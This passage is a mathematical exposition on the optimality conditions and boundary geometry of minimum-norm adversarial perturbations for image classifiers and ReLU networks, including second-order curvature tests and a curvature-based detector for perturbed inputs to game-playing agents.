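Let x₀ = (0, 0), with gaps f₁ = 2 − x₁ and f₂ = 2 − x₂. Only one gap has to reach zero, so the nearest boundary points are (2, 0) and (0, 2), both at a distance of 2. The two rivals are not tied at either point. The boundaries cross at (2, 2), which is 2.83 away. The perturbation δ = (2, 2) is a combination of the two gradients with multipliers of 2 each, and it would be the solution if both gaps had to reach zero.

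*A comparison of first-order methods for the numerical solution of or-constrained optimization* (Mehlitz, 2019) treats such problems in general, where each constraint has the form "G ≤ 0 or H ≤ 0". If both functions are zero at a local minimiser and the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, both multipliers must be zero. This is because steps into either set are allowed, so the negative gradient of the objective must be a non-negative multiple of both ∇G and ∇H, which is possible only if it is zero. In the untargeted problem, with no other active constraints, that would require δ* = 0, so no minimiser can lie at a tie of this kind.

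Mehlitz also defines a weaker condition that allows both multipliers to be positive, and the point (2, 2) satisfies it. Auxiliary variables can put the "or" into a form that standard solvers can handle, but this can create stationary points that the original problem does not have. Solving a separate problem for each rival class avoids both difficulties.

### Limits on the pixel values

Pixels have a lowest and a highest possible value, so x₀ + δ must also stay between these limits. With α_i as the multiplier of the upper limit on pixel i, β_i as that of the lower limit, and g_i as the i-th component of ∇f(x*), stationarity for a single gap constraint becomes

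δ*_i + ηg_i + α_i − β_i = 0.

By complementary slackness, α_i is zero unless pixel i ends at its upper limit, and β_i is zero unless the pixel ends at its lower limit.

The earlier linear example had f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and x₀ = (3, 4), and its smallest perturbation led to (0.6, 0.8). A limit of x₂ ≥ 2 excludes that point. The second pixel can now fall only to 2, where the gap is zero if x₁ = −1. The new perturbation is (−4, −2), and its length rises from 4 to √20 (about 4.47). The first coordinate of the stationarity condition is −4 + 3η = 0, so η rises from 0.8 to 4/3. The second is −2 + 4η − β₂ = 0, so β₂ = 10/3.

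The multiplier of an active pixel limit is the amount by which the limit reduces that pixel's change. With η = 4/3 and no limit, stationarity would require the second pixel to change by −4η = −16/3. The limit allows a change of only −2, and the difference in size is β₂ = 10/3.

Hein and Andriushchenko prove that, for every linear classifier with pixels between 0 and 1, the smallest perturbation in Euclidean norm changes each pixel by −ηg_i or stops it at its limit, whichever comes first. Here g is the gradient of the gap between the two classes' scores. As η increases from zero, the gap falls and one pixel after another reaches its limit. Their algorithm sorts the values of η at which pixels reach their limits, then finds the value that brings the gap to zero. For d pixels, this takes time proportional to d log d.

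If we instead solved the problem without pixel limits and then clipped the solution to the allowed range, we would get (0.6, 2), where the gap is still 4.8 and the class has not changed. The other pixels must change more to make up for those that reach their limits, so η must rise. JMA, whose derivation ignores the pixel limits, clips after each step and relies on further steps to make up the difference.

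Limits also change the results for the other two norms. Under ℓ∞, every pixel with a non-zero weight changes by the same amount or stops at its limit. Under ℓ1, the pixel with the steepest slope changes first, but once it reaches its limit the next steepest takes over. In the example, with only one other pixel available, all three norms give the same perturbation, (−4, −2):

| Norm | Distance without the limit | Distance with x₂ ≥ 2 |
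|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 5 | 6 |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 4.47 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.86 | 4 |

Two results for the Euclidean norm no longer hold once a pixel limit has a positive multiplier. The distance no longer equals η times the length of the gradient, which would be 6.67 here. The perturbation also no longer meets the boundary at a right angle, since the cosine of the angle between −δ* and the gradient is 0.89 instead of 1. A test that required a cosine of 1 would reject the true minimiser. This is a practical problem for images such as handwritten digits, where most of the background pixels are already at their lower limit. A better test would compare δ* with −η∇f(x*) only for pixels strictly between their limits, and check the signs of α_i and β_i for the others.

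Pixel limits can also leave the problem with no solution. If we add x₁ ≥ 0 to the example, the gap is lowest at the corner (0, 2), where it is 3, so no allowed perturbation changes the class. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB algorithm, covers this case because the boundary of a linear approximation can lie entirely outside the allowed range even when the true boundary does not. In that case, the algorithm moves every pixel to whichever limit brings the image closer to the approximate boundary.

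Outside image classification, the limits often relate several features to each other. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of debt-to-income ratios in credit scoring and rules about packet flows in computer networks. A perturbation that breaks such a rule may fool the classifier but produce an implausible input that is easy to detect. The paper allows any differentiable constraints and gives each one its own multiplier, as in the general KKT conditions. It also requires the gap to be at most about −0.0001, because it does not count a tie as a change.

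### When no multiplier exists

Every equation above requires multipliers to exist. For a single constraint, a non-zero gradient at x* guarantees this and is called the constraint qualification. It fails for f(x) = (x − 1)² with x₀ = 0. The gap f reaches zero only at x = 1, so δ* = 1 is the unique solution, but the derivative of f is 0 there and no multiplier exists.

The squared gap differs from the cubic gap (2 − x)³, whose gradient also vanishes at the boundary. The cubic gap becomes negative beyond x = 2, so the boundary separates two classes, and replacing the gap with its cube root, 2 − x, restores the multiplier. The squared gap never becomes negative, so the other class only ties with the correct one at a single point, and adding any positive constant to the gap would leave no solution.

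Both examples require f = 0 and ∇f = 0 at the same point. In d dimensions, these are d + 1 equations in d unknowns, so a smooth gap with no special structure should rarely have such a point.

With several constraints, the multipliers are also unique if the active constraints' gradients are linearly independent. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification is weaker than linear independence. When all the constraints are inequalities, it requires a single direction d with ∇g_i·d < 0 for every active constraint g_i. For a targeted change, this means some small change to the input raises the target's score relative to all the tied classes at once.

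Neither qualification is necessary for multipliers to exist. For example, a minimiser always has multipliers if every constraint is linear. If the pixel example has the limit x₁ ≥ −1 as well as x₂ ≥ 2, the only feasible point is (−1, 2). No direction decreases all three active constraint functions, so the Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification fails. Multipliers still exist but are not unique, since η can be any number from 4/3 upwards, with β₁ = 3η − 4 and β₂ = 4η − 2.

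The Fritz John conditions need no constraint qualification because they also give the objective a multiplier, λ₀ ≥ 0. With one constraint, every local minimiser δ* satisfies the stationarity equation λ₀δ* + η∇f(x*) = 0 for some λ₀ and η that are not both zero. But in the squared example λ₀ must be zero, and the equation then holds for any δ* that ends at a boundary point with zero gradient, whatever its length.

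The KKT conditions use the gradient at x*, so a zero gradient at the original input x₀ does not affect whether a multiplier exists. For f(x) = 1 − x² and x₀ = 0, the gradient is zero at x₀, but at x* = 1 it is −2 and the multiplier is ½. A search that follows the gradient from x₀ has no direction to move in, even though the solution is regular.

In real networks, this happens most easily when the search uses softmax probabilities instead of logits. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the probability of the correct class changes by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per unit change in the gap. At the boundary, where both probabilities are ½, it changes by ¼. Using the probability minus ½ as the constraint would therefore only multiply η by four, but leave almost no gradient at x₀. Tondi and colleagues give this as a reason for using logits.

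### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum s of its inputs plus a constant and outputs max(0, s). The unit is on when s is positive and off when s is negative. As long as no unit switches, the network is an affine function of its input. Croce and Hein (2018) derive this function explicitly in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, along with the linear inequalities, one per hidden unit, that describe where it applies. These inequalities divide the input space into finitely many polytopes called linear regions. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that the decision boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces.

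*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics* gives the linear formula R = f(x₀)/‖w‖ as the distance from a point to the part of the boundary in the same region. This is correct only if the point nearest x₀ on the flat boundary, extended beyond the region, lies inside the region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) states a version that includes this condition. If the extended boundary is no farther from x₀ than the edge of the region, the linear formula gives R exactly. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on R.

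*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) observes that the distance to each flat piece of the boundary has a single critical point, and that the difficulty comes from the number of regions and how their pieces fit together. The gap between class scores has a kink where pieces meet, and the nearest boundary point can be at such a kink.

A network with one ReLU unit is enough to show this. Let x₀ = (0, 1) and

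f(x) = 2 − x₁ − x₂ + 2 max(0, x₂).

The gradient is (−1, 1) where x₂ is positive and (−1, −1) where it is negative. The gap is zero or less where x₁ ≥ 2 + |x₂|, a wedge with its tip at (2, 0). The tip is the nearest point of the wedge to x₀, so δ* = (2, −1) and R = √5. But δ* isn't a multiple of either gradient, so the ordinary stationarity condition fails for both.

The Clarke subdifferential replaces the missing gradient. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) defines it by taking all the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable, together with all their weighted averages. For the function max(0, s) at s = 0, this is the interval from 0 to 1. For f at the tip of the wedge, it is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1). Writing ∂°f for it, stationarity becomes

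δ* = −ηv for some v in ∂°f(x*), with η ≥ 0.

In the example, v = ¾(−1, 1) + ¼(−1, −1) = (−1, 0.5) and δ* = −2v, so η = 2. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) states the general result that a local minimiser is a KKT point in this sense if it satisfies the version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification for functions with kinks. With a single constraint, the qualification requires that ∂°f(x*) does not contain the zero vector.

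Clarke's condition is weaker than ordinary stationarity because, at a kink, it only requires some weighted average of the neighbouring gradients to satisfy the stationarity equation. For example, let f(x) = 2 − x₁ − |x₂| and x₀ = (0, 0). At (2, 0), the segment between the gradients of the two pieces contains (−1, 0), so the condition holds with η = 2. But moving from (2, 0) along the boundary in either direction immediately shortens the perturbation, and the boundary point (1, 1) is at a distance of 1.41 instead of 2. Since f is the smaller of 2 − x₁ − x₂ and 2 − x₁ + x₂, the point (2, 0) is equivalent to a tie between two rival classes, where stationarity has to hold for each class separately.

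Checking the regions one at a time separates the two cases. Croce and Hein minimise the size of δ for one rival class in one region, subject to the gap constraint, the region's inequalities and the pixel limits. With the Euclidean norm this is a convex quadratic program, so its KKT points are its minimisers. Each hidden unit has its own multiplier, for the inequality that keeps the input on one side of that unit's kink.

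In the wedge example, the unit's multiplier at (2, 0) is 1 on the side x₂ ≥ 0 and 3 on the side x₂ ≤ 0. Both are non-negative, so the tip is the nearest point on each side and therefore a minimiser. In the second example, stationarity would require a multiplier of −2 on both sides, so (2, 0) is not a minimiser on either. The test is exact but can require a lot of computation, because up to 2^m regions can meet at a point where m units are at zero.

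The solution of a minimisation problem can lie on a kink, even though kinks fill no volume in the input space and a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one. Croce and Hein report that the solution for one region typically lies on its edge, often where several units are at zero. Many of these solutions are not minimisers of the whole problem, because a neighbouring region may contain a closer point on the decision boundary. *E-Globe* (2026), a system for verifying networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, writes each ReLU as a pair of inequalities of which at least one must be an equality. The usual constraint qualifications can fail for this formulation when a unit is exactly at zero, but usually only a small fraction of the units were at zero in the solutions it found. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's observation, since a few units out of hundreds are enough to put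 a point on several kinks.

Kinks also affect numerical checks of the conditions. Standard software sets the derivative of max(0, s) at s = 0 to zero, so it uses the gradient from only one side. At the tip of the wedge, it would return (−1, −1), whose cosine with −δ* is 0.32, and the right-angle test would reject a correct solution. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) describes the same problem for search algorithms. At the edge of a region, ordinary gradient descent rarely accounts for directions that would switch a unit on, even when these lead to a better result.

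The computed gradient can be wrong even where the gap has no kink. For example, max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, x − 1) equals 1 − x for every x, so its derivative is −1 everywhere. At x = 1, however, both units are at zero and the software returns a derivative of 0. This happens because applying the chain rule to Clarke subdifferentials gives a set that contains the true subdifferential but may be larger, as *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions* notes. For x₀ = 0, the smallest perturbation is δ* = 1 with η = 1, but the computed gradient would make it seem that no multiplier exists.

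## When does a local minimiser exist, and which KKT points are not minimisers?

A minimiser satisfies the KKT conditions, but other points can also satisfy them, and the conditions do not guarantee that a minimiser exists. Existence follows from the continuity of f. Distinguishing minimisers from other KKT points requires the second derivatives of f, which determine how the decision boundary curves near the input.

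### Existence

Suppose f is continuous and some input x̂ has f(x̂) ≤ 0. The smallest perturbation cannot be longer than ‖x̂ − x₀‖, so we need only consider perturbations up to that length. Those with f(x₀ + δ) ≤ 0 form a bounded, non-empty set. The set is also closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, because f is continuous and so remains at or below zero in the limit. Every continuous function, including any norm, attains its minimum on such a set. A global minimiser therefore exists, and it is also a local minimiser. The same argument works with pixel limits if x̂ satisfies them.

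As noted earlier, requiring f < 0 rules out a smallest perturbation. It can also change the distance. For example, the gap f(x) = (x − 1)²(3 − x) touches zero at x = 1 but becomes negative only beyond x = 3. The distance from x₀ = 0 is therefore 1 if a tie counts as a change and 3 if f < 0 is required, although perturbations with f < 0 can only approach length 3.

Paiton and colleagues write their problem with the strict inequality, which does no harm in practice because a numerical solver stops at a finite tolerance. Brau and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assigning every tie to an extra class 0, which indicates that the classification cannot be trusted, so an input leaves the correct class as soon as it reaches the boundary.

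A smallest perturbation may also fail to exist when the gap is discontinuous. For example, if a classifier rounds its input before processing it, the gap can jump from 1 to −1 immediately after x = 1. Stored images avoid this problem because, with 256 levels per pixel, there are only finitely many of them, so one of those in another class must be nearest. But the KKT conditions do not apply to a finite set of images, because it has no directions to differentiate along.

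If the classifier's output never changes, no minimiser exists, and R is infinite by convention. This happens when the gap is f(x) = 1 + x², which is always positive. Pixel limits can have the same effect, as in the earlier example with the corner (0, 2). They also restrict the directions in which an allowed perturbation can reach the boundary. For a network trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions in six-dimensional subspaces chosen to keep the boundary close. In 90% of these directions, the boundary lay outside the allowed pixel range.

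### Uniqueness

In the Euclidean norm, almost every input has only one nearest boundary point. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with f ≤ 0, so that R = d(x₀). Moving x changes d(x) by at most the distance moved, so by Rademacher's theorem d is differentiable everywhere except on a set with no volume.

Now suppose d is differentiable at x₀, and let p be a nearest boundary point. Walking from x₀ straight towards p reduces d at a rate of one, the fastest rate possible. The gradient of d at x₀ must therefore be the unit vector that points from p to x₀, which gives

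p = x₀ − R∇d(x₀).

The right-hand side does not depend on which nearest point we chose, so there is only one.

The centre of a circular boundary is an exception. Let f(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² in two dimensions, so that the correct class is the inside of the unit circle. Every boundary point is at a distance of 1 from the centre and satisfies the KKT conditions with η = ½. If we move x₀ to (0.1, 0), the only nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.9. A tiny shift from the centre therefore determines the direction of δ* but hardly changes R.

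Brau and colleagues use a theorem that, for every smooth, bounded boundary, there is a distance σ₀ such that each input closer than σ₀ to the boundary has a unique nearest point on it. For the unit circle, σ₀ is 1, the distance from the boundary to the centre.

The other norms can have ties everywhere. With two pixels and f(x) = 1 − x₁, every (1, s) with s between −1 and 1 is a smallest ℓ∞ perturbation from the origin, and choosing a different x₀ does not remove the tie. The rate argument fails here because the ℓ∞ distance falls at a rate of one along many directions.

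### The second-order test

Take a KKT point x* = x₀ + δ* where the gradient of f is not zero, and write H for ∇²f(x*), the matrix of second derivatives. A unit vector t is tangent to the boundary if t·∇f(x*) = 0. Consider a curve on the boundary that leaves x* in the direction t:

x(s) = x* + s t + ½s² a + …

The vector a describes how the curve bends. Since f stays at zero along the curve, its second derivative with respect to s is zero as well:

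tᵀHt + ∇f(x*)·a = 0.

Half the squared distance from x₀ to the curve is

½‖x(s) − x₀‖² = ½R² + s δ*·t + ½s²(1 + δ*·a) + …

Stationarity says that δ* = −η∇f(x*). The term with δ*·t therefore vanishes, and δ*·a equals η tᵀHt. To second order, moving along the boundary changes half the squared distance by

½s² tᵀ(I + ηH)t.

If tᵀ(I + ηH)t is negative for some tangent direction t, a small step along the boundary in that direction shortens the perturbation, so x* is not a local minimiser. If it is positive for every tangent direction, every other feasible perturbation nearby is longer, so x* is a strict local minimiser. We do not need to check inputs beyond the boundary separately, because shortening their perturbations slightly brings them back to it. If it is zero for some tangent direction and negative for none, this test cannot determine whether x* is a local minimiser.

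Ye proves both halves in general form and shows that, where the strict inequality holds, the objective grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the minimiser. Ye proves the sufficient condition for equality constraints, then extends it to inequalities by treating each active one as an equation. This extension is valid only if the active constraints have positive multipliers. For example, when minimising −u² subject to u ≤ 0, the point u = 0 satisfies the KKT conditions with a zero multiplier and has no tangent directions to test, but it has the largest objective value of any feasible point. In the minimum-norm problem η is positive, so the extension holds, but a pixel that ends at its limit with a zero multiplier would need a separate check.

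The derivation also assumes that the boundary is a smooth surface near x*. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) state in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that this holds with probability 1 for a two-class network that has smooth activation functions and is trained by gradient descent from random initial weights.

### What the test says about curvature

The curvature of the boundary towards the input, in the tangent direction t, is

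k(t) = −tᵀHt / ‖∇f(x*)‖.

It is positive where the boundary wraps around the input, as a circle wraps around a point inside it. It is zero where the boundary is flat and negative where the boundary bends away. Since η = R/‖∇f(x*)‖, the second-order test becomes

R k(t) < 1 for every tangent direction t.

The radius of curvature is 1/k(t), so a boundary that curves around the input meets the condition only if its radius of curvature exceeds the distance R. Paiton and colleagues give the same condition for the nearest boundary point. The ball of radius R around x₀ touches the boundary at x*. If the boundary curves around x₀ more tightly than the ball does, it enters the ball next to x*, and the boundary points inside are closer to x₀ than x* is. A boundary that is flat or bends away from x₀ always meets the condition.

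A KKT point is not a local minimiser if R k(t) is above 1 in even one tangent direction t. For a CIFAR-10 image there are 3,071 independent tangent directions, so the test must use the largest curvature towards the input, not the average.

### A KKT point that is not a minimiser

Let x₀ = (0, 0) and

f(x) = 1 − (κ/2)x₁² − x₂.

The boundary is the parabola x₂ = 1 − (κ/2)x₁². For positive κ it opens downwards and wraps around the input. The gradient is (−κx₁, −1), so stationarity requires

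x₁ = ηκx₁ and x₂ = η.

One solution is x₁ = 0, which gives the boundary point (0, 1) with η = 1 and a distance of 1. The curvature there is κ, so this point is a strict local minimiser for κ < 1 and not a minimiser for κ > 1. If x₁ is not zero, then η = 1/κ and x₂ = 1/κ. Putting this into the equation of the boundary gives

x₁² = (2/κ)(1 − 1/κ),

which has solutions only for κ > 1. Two new KKT points therefore appear exactly when the old one stops being a minimiser.

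For κ = 2, the minimisers are (±0.707, 0.5), with η = 0.5 and a distance of √0.75 (about 0.866). Along the boundary, the squared distance is 1 − x₁² + x₁⁴, which decreases as x₁ moves away from 0 in either direction and reaches its minimum at x₁² = ½. The second-order test gives the same result. At (0, 1), 1 − R k = 1 − 2 = −1. At each of the other two points, the curvature towards the input is 0.385, so 1 − R k = 2/3.

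Like the centre of the circle, the input x₀ in this example has more than one nearest point. It has two, and moving x₀ slightly to the right would leave only the right-hand one nearest.

A search can easily miss the smallest perturbation. The gradient at x₀ is (0, −1), so following it leads straight to (0, 1), where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. This point satisfies the first-order conditions, but its distance from x₀ is 15% larger than the minimum.

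At κ = 1, the test value is zero, so whether (0, 1) is a minimiser depends on higher derivatives. The squared distance along the boundary is 1 + x₁⁴/4, so (0, 1) is still a minimiser. Subtracting x₁⁴ from the gap leaves its first and second derivatives at (0, 1) unchanged, but the squared distance becomes 1 − (7/4)x₁⁴ plus higher powers of x₁, so (0, 1) is no longer a minimiser.

### Other norms and pixel limits

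The same boundary point can be a minimiser in one norm and not in another. For κ = 2, the point (0, 1) satisfies the first-order conditions in all three norms:

| Norm | Is (0, 1) a local minimiser? | Smallest distance | Nearest boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Yes | 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) |
| ℓ2 | No | 0.866 | (±0.707, 0.5) |
| ℓ∞ | No | 0.618 | (±0.618, 0.618) |

In ℓ1, changing the first pixel by s adds |s| to the norm, while the curvature allows the change in the second pixel to shrink by only s², so the norm increases for small nonzero s. In ℓ∞, the first pixel can change without increasing the norm, and any change in it lowers the gap, so a smaller perturbation can also change the classifier's output.

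In ℓ∞, a KKT point x* is a strict local minimiser, however much the boundary bends, if the gradient there is non-zero in every coordinate. Every pixel then changes by exactly R, in the direction opposite to its gradient component g_i. A small further change h keeps the norm at or below R only if it moves no pixel farther from its original value. Every product g_i h_i is then zero or positive, so the gap rises to first order unless h is zero. The argument fails at (0, 1) because the first gradient component is zero.

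Pixel limits with positive multipliers also make the Euclidean test easier to pass for a given η. Those pixels must stay fixed to first order, so the test only has to hold for tangent directions that leave them unchanged. With such limits, the test should use I + ηH instead of R k(t), because η no longer equals R divided by the length of the gradient.

### ReLU networks

If x* is not at a kink, the gap of a ReLU network is affine near x*, so H is zero and tᵀ(I + ηH)t = 1 for every unit tangent vector t. Every such KKT point is therefore a strict local minimiser in the Euclidean norm. In a ReLU network, points like (0, 1) in the parabola example can occur only at kinks, which need the region-by-region check described earlier.

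This does not make the global minimiser easier to find. Suppose we replace x₁² in the κ = 2 example with a piecewise linear function that agrees with it at x₁ = ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and so on, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. The top of the boundary is then flat between x₁ = −0.1 and x₁ = 0.1, so (0, 0.99) becomes a strict local minimiser. Its distance of 0.99 is still about 15% larger than the global minimum distance.

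The two minimisers of the smooth problem have also become four, at (±0.664, 0.553) and (±0.733, 0.458), with distances of 0.8643 and 0.8639. The boundary now has five local minimisers, although it hardly differs from the parabola.

In a ReLU network, the second-order test thus describes only the flat piece that contains x*, and that piece may be much smaller than R. The rest of the problem depends on how the slope changes from piece to piece. To measure curvature at all, researchers either train networks with smooth activation functions or estimate it from differences between gradients at nearby points.

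### Curvature measured near real inputs

Early studies found different boundary curvatures in random and trained networks. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that, in networks with random weights, some of the boundary's principal curvatures (its curvatures along the perpendicular directions in which it bends most and least) grew exponentially with the number of layers. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined two trained networks, LeNet and NiN, at boundary points close to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The large majority of the principal curvatures were approximately zero, with a few clearly positive or negative.

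Different images shared many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues computed common directions from 100 training images and found that the LeNet boundary was also strongly curved along them near 1,000 unseen images. A partial second-order test could therefore check a few hundred shared directions instead of thousands. Such a test could prove that a point is not a minimiser, but not that it is one.

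The sign of the curvature is less clear. Fawzi and colleagues report a bias towards negative values, which by their formula mean that the boundary wraps around the input. Paiton and colleagues also find that the mean curvature near inputs tends to be negative in ordinarily trained networks, but in their convention negative values mean that the boundary bends away from the input, so the two findings contradict each other.

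The second-order condition makes a curvature bias away from the input more plausible, because at a true nearest point it limits curvature towards the input to at most 1/R but does not limit curvature away from it. Measurements at nearest points cannot show how often KKT points fail this condition, because a point that failed it would not be the nearest.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and they tested them on spheres, whose curvature is known. On spheres of radius 1, the formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* had an average error of 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten. The formula computes one value per input dimension, although the boundary has one dimension fewer. One superfluous zero would cause exactly these errors if all the other curvatures were correct. The expression for k(t) above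 is therefore sound.

A second formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis, was much less accurate, with an average error of 24 on the unit circle. It omits a normalisation of the gradient, and Fawzi and colleagues give the same projection in their 2017 paper. The omission may be only a misprint, but it is a reason to rely more on their general finding of flatness than on the details.

Paiton and colleagues used two versions of a ResNet-50 with smooth activation functions, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially with perturbations of size 0.5. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They found 50 such perturbations for every image. They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images and found it larger within the subspaces these perturbations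 span than within random subspaces.

Their results show that the boundary around an ordinarily trained network's inputs is not a single plane, even approximately. If ten mutually perpendicular perturbations of length at most 0.25 all reach a plane, its distance from the input is at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.079. The accuracies they report imply that the tenth perturbation was no longer than 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images and the first was longer than 0.1 for 54, so at least 43 images meet both conditions. For these images, the boundary could be a single plane only if the search overestimated the shortest distance by more than a quarter.

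Either the boundary wraps around these inputs, or several separate pieces of it lie at similar distances. Separate pieces are quite possible, because the perturbations could lead to any of the nine rival classes, each with its own boundary and nearest point. In Paiton and colleagues' two-dimensional cross-sections, the distance usually changed smoothly between one perturbation's direction and another, but sometimes the boundary was much farther away in between, so the distance had more than one local minimum within that cross-section.

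*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated curvature from only a network's output class, by fitting circles to the boundary during an attack. Each estimate is the curvature multiplied by the distance to the current boundary point. The average logarithm of the estimates was between −0.63 and 1.58 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and between −3.41 and −0.74 for seven robust networks with the same architecture. For ImageNet, it was between 3.24 and 3.44 for a standard ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 2.36 for three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

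A boundary that bulges towards the input, as the fitted circles do, always passes the second-order test because it bends away from the input on either side. It passes even when the logarithm is positive, which means that the product exceeds 1. The boundary points were also far from the nearest ones, at distances of 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10. The estimates support Paiton and colleagues' finding that robust training flattens the boundary, but they do not measure how many KKT points fail the test.

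None of these studies counted local minimisers. A mostly flat boundary makes it likely that a KKT point is a local minimiser, so a search is less likely to end at a point like (0, 1). There can still be many local minimisers, since every flat piece can have one. The distances to perpendicular boundary points suggest that many inputs have several, often of similar length. A second-order test would then seldom reject a candidate, and the main risk would be accepting a local minimiser that passes every local check but is longer than the smallest perturbation.

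### Inputs close to the boundary

The geometry is simpler for inputs close to the boundary, where the error bound of Brau and colleagues applies. Their search computes the gradient once, at x₀, and moves along the negative gradient until it first reaches the boundary, at a distance t ≥ R.

Their upper bound on t assumes a smooth, bounded boundary with a non-zero gradient everywhere on it. Close enough to such a boundary, the gradients at x₀ and x* differ in direction by less than a chosen angle α. In addition, the part of the boundary within a distance R of x* lies in a thin slab around its tangent plane, extending βR to each side. A line from x₀ has to travel (1 + β)R in the perpendicular direction to reach the far side of the slab, and its tilt lengthens the path by at most 1/cos α. Choosing β = cos 2α gives

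R ≤ t ≤ 2 cos(α) R

for angles up to 45°. The factor 2 cos α lies between √2 and 2. A factor close to √2 requires an almost flat slab, so it holds only for inputs very close to the boundary.

Let m be the smallest gradient length and M the largest norm of the second-derivative matrix in a neighbourhood of the boundary where nearest points are unique and the gradient is never zero. Brau and colleagues balance their two requirements at a factor of 1.461. Their formulas then cover every input in that neighbourhood that is closer to the boundary than about 0.135 m/M. No curvature of the boundary exceeds M/m, so R k(t) is below about 0.135 for all these inputs, and they pass the second-order test by a wide margin.

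Nobody can easily compute m and M for a deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the range of validity from data. They compared t with a reference distance from a much slower search, which took up to 10,000 steps for each of several penalty weights. The last column gives the smallest reference distance at which t was more than 1.461 times as large, in a random 60% of the test images:

| Dataset | Average t | Average reference distance | Estimated range |
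|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.65 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 3.67 | 2.62 | 0.58 |

On all four datasets, the estimated range is well below the average distance. On CIFAR-10, the average t is more than twice the average reference distance, so even the loosest version of the bound fails for a substantial share of the images. The gradient at x₀ is a reliable guide for inputs already near the boundary but a poor one for typical inputs.

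Within the range, R should be at least t/1.461. Brau and colleagues tested this with four attacks limited to perturbations of that size. For MNIST and GTSRB, no attack succeeded on an image within the range. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded on one image in each dataset, so an estimated range does not guarantee the bound. The theorem also requires f to be smooth, and ReLU networks are not. Brau and colleagues argue that such a network can stand for a rounded version of a smooth function, but this is an unproven assumption about the network. A later section explains how bounding the curvature everywhere can turn the same idea into a proof.

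### Detecting perturbed inputs by their curvature

The second-order condition also says something about the perturbed input itself. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use it to detect perturbed observations given to agents that play Atari games. They model the attacker as minimising

J(x) + D(x),

where J is the cross-entropy loss for the action that the attacker wants and D is a convex penalty for moving away from the original observation. If D is (c/2)‖x − x₀‖², its second-derivative matrix is cI. At a local minimiser, the matrix cI + ∇²J cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so no eigenvalue of ∇²J can be below −c. This resembles the condition on I + ηH, except that a penalty replaces the constraint and the condition therefore covers all directions, not only tangent ones.

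An unperturbed observation does not come from such a minimisation, so J can have much more negative curvature there. Computing the smallest eigenvalue for every frame of a game would take too long. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen instead take one small step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient and measure how much the loss at the new point differs from a linear prediction. To second order, this difference depends only on the curvature along the step. Their detector needs one gradient and two evaluations of the network. It flags an observation if the difference is too many standard deviations from its average in an unperturbed game.

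They tested the detector on seven games, with a threshold that flagged 1% of unperturbed observations. It detected at least 99.4% of perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for small perturbations, it detected between 71.3% and 98.8%, depending on the game. An earlier detector based on random noise caught at most 11.8% of these perturbations.

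The results only partly fit the theory. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises almost exactly the kind of objective that the proof assumes, while the fast gradient sign method does not minimise any objective to convergence. If the second-order condition were the whole explanation, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations should be easier to detect than those from the fast gradient sign method, but they were harder. The proof also gives no bound on the curvature at unperturbed observations, so the more negative curvature there is an empirical finding about these agents.

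An attacker who knows about the detector can add its measurement to the objective and minimise both. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried this with up to 30,000 iterations, accepting at most a 10% loss in the attack's effect on the agent. Detection rates fell to between 38.1% and 84.9%. In the game Seaquest, the detector missed more than 60% of the perturbations, so an attacker can hide much of the curvature signal while losing little of the attack's effect.

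## What does a multiplier say about the sensitivity of a decision?

Suppose the wrong class has to beat the correct one by t instead of merely tying with it. The constraint becomes f(x₀ + δ) ≤ −t, and the smallest perturbation that satisfies it has size R(t), with R(0) = R. The multipliers μ and η are the derivatives of R(t) and R(t)²/2 at t = 0, so requiring a small lead t increases the size of the smallest perturbation by about μt.

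### Deriving the rates

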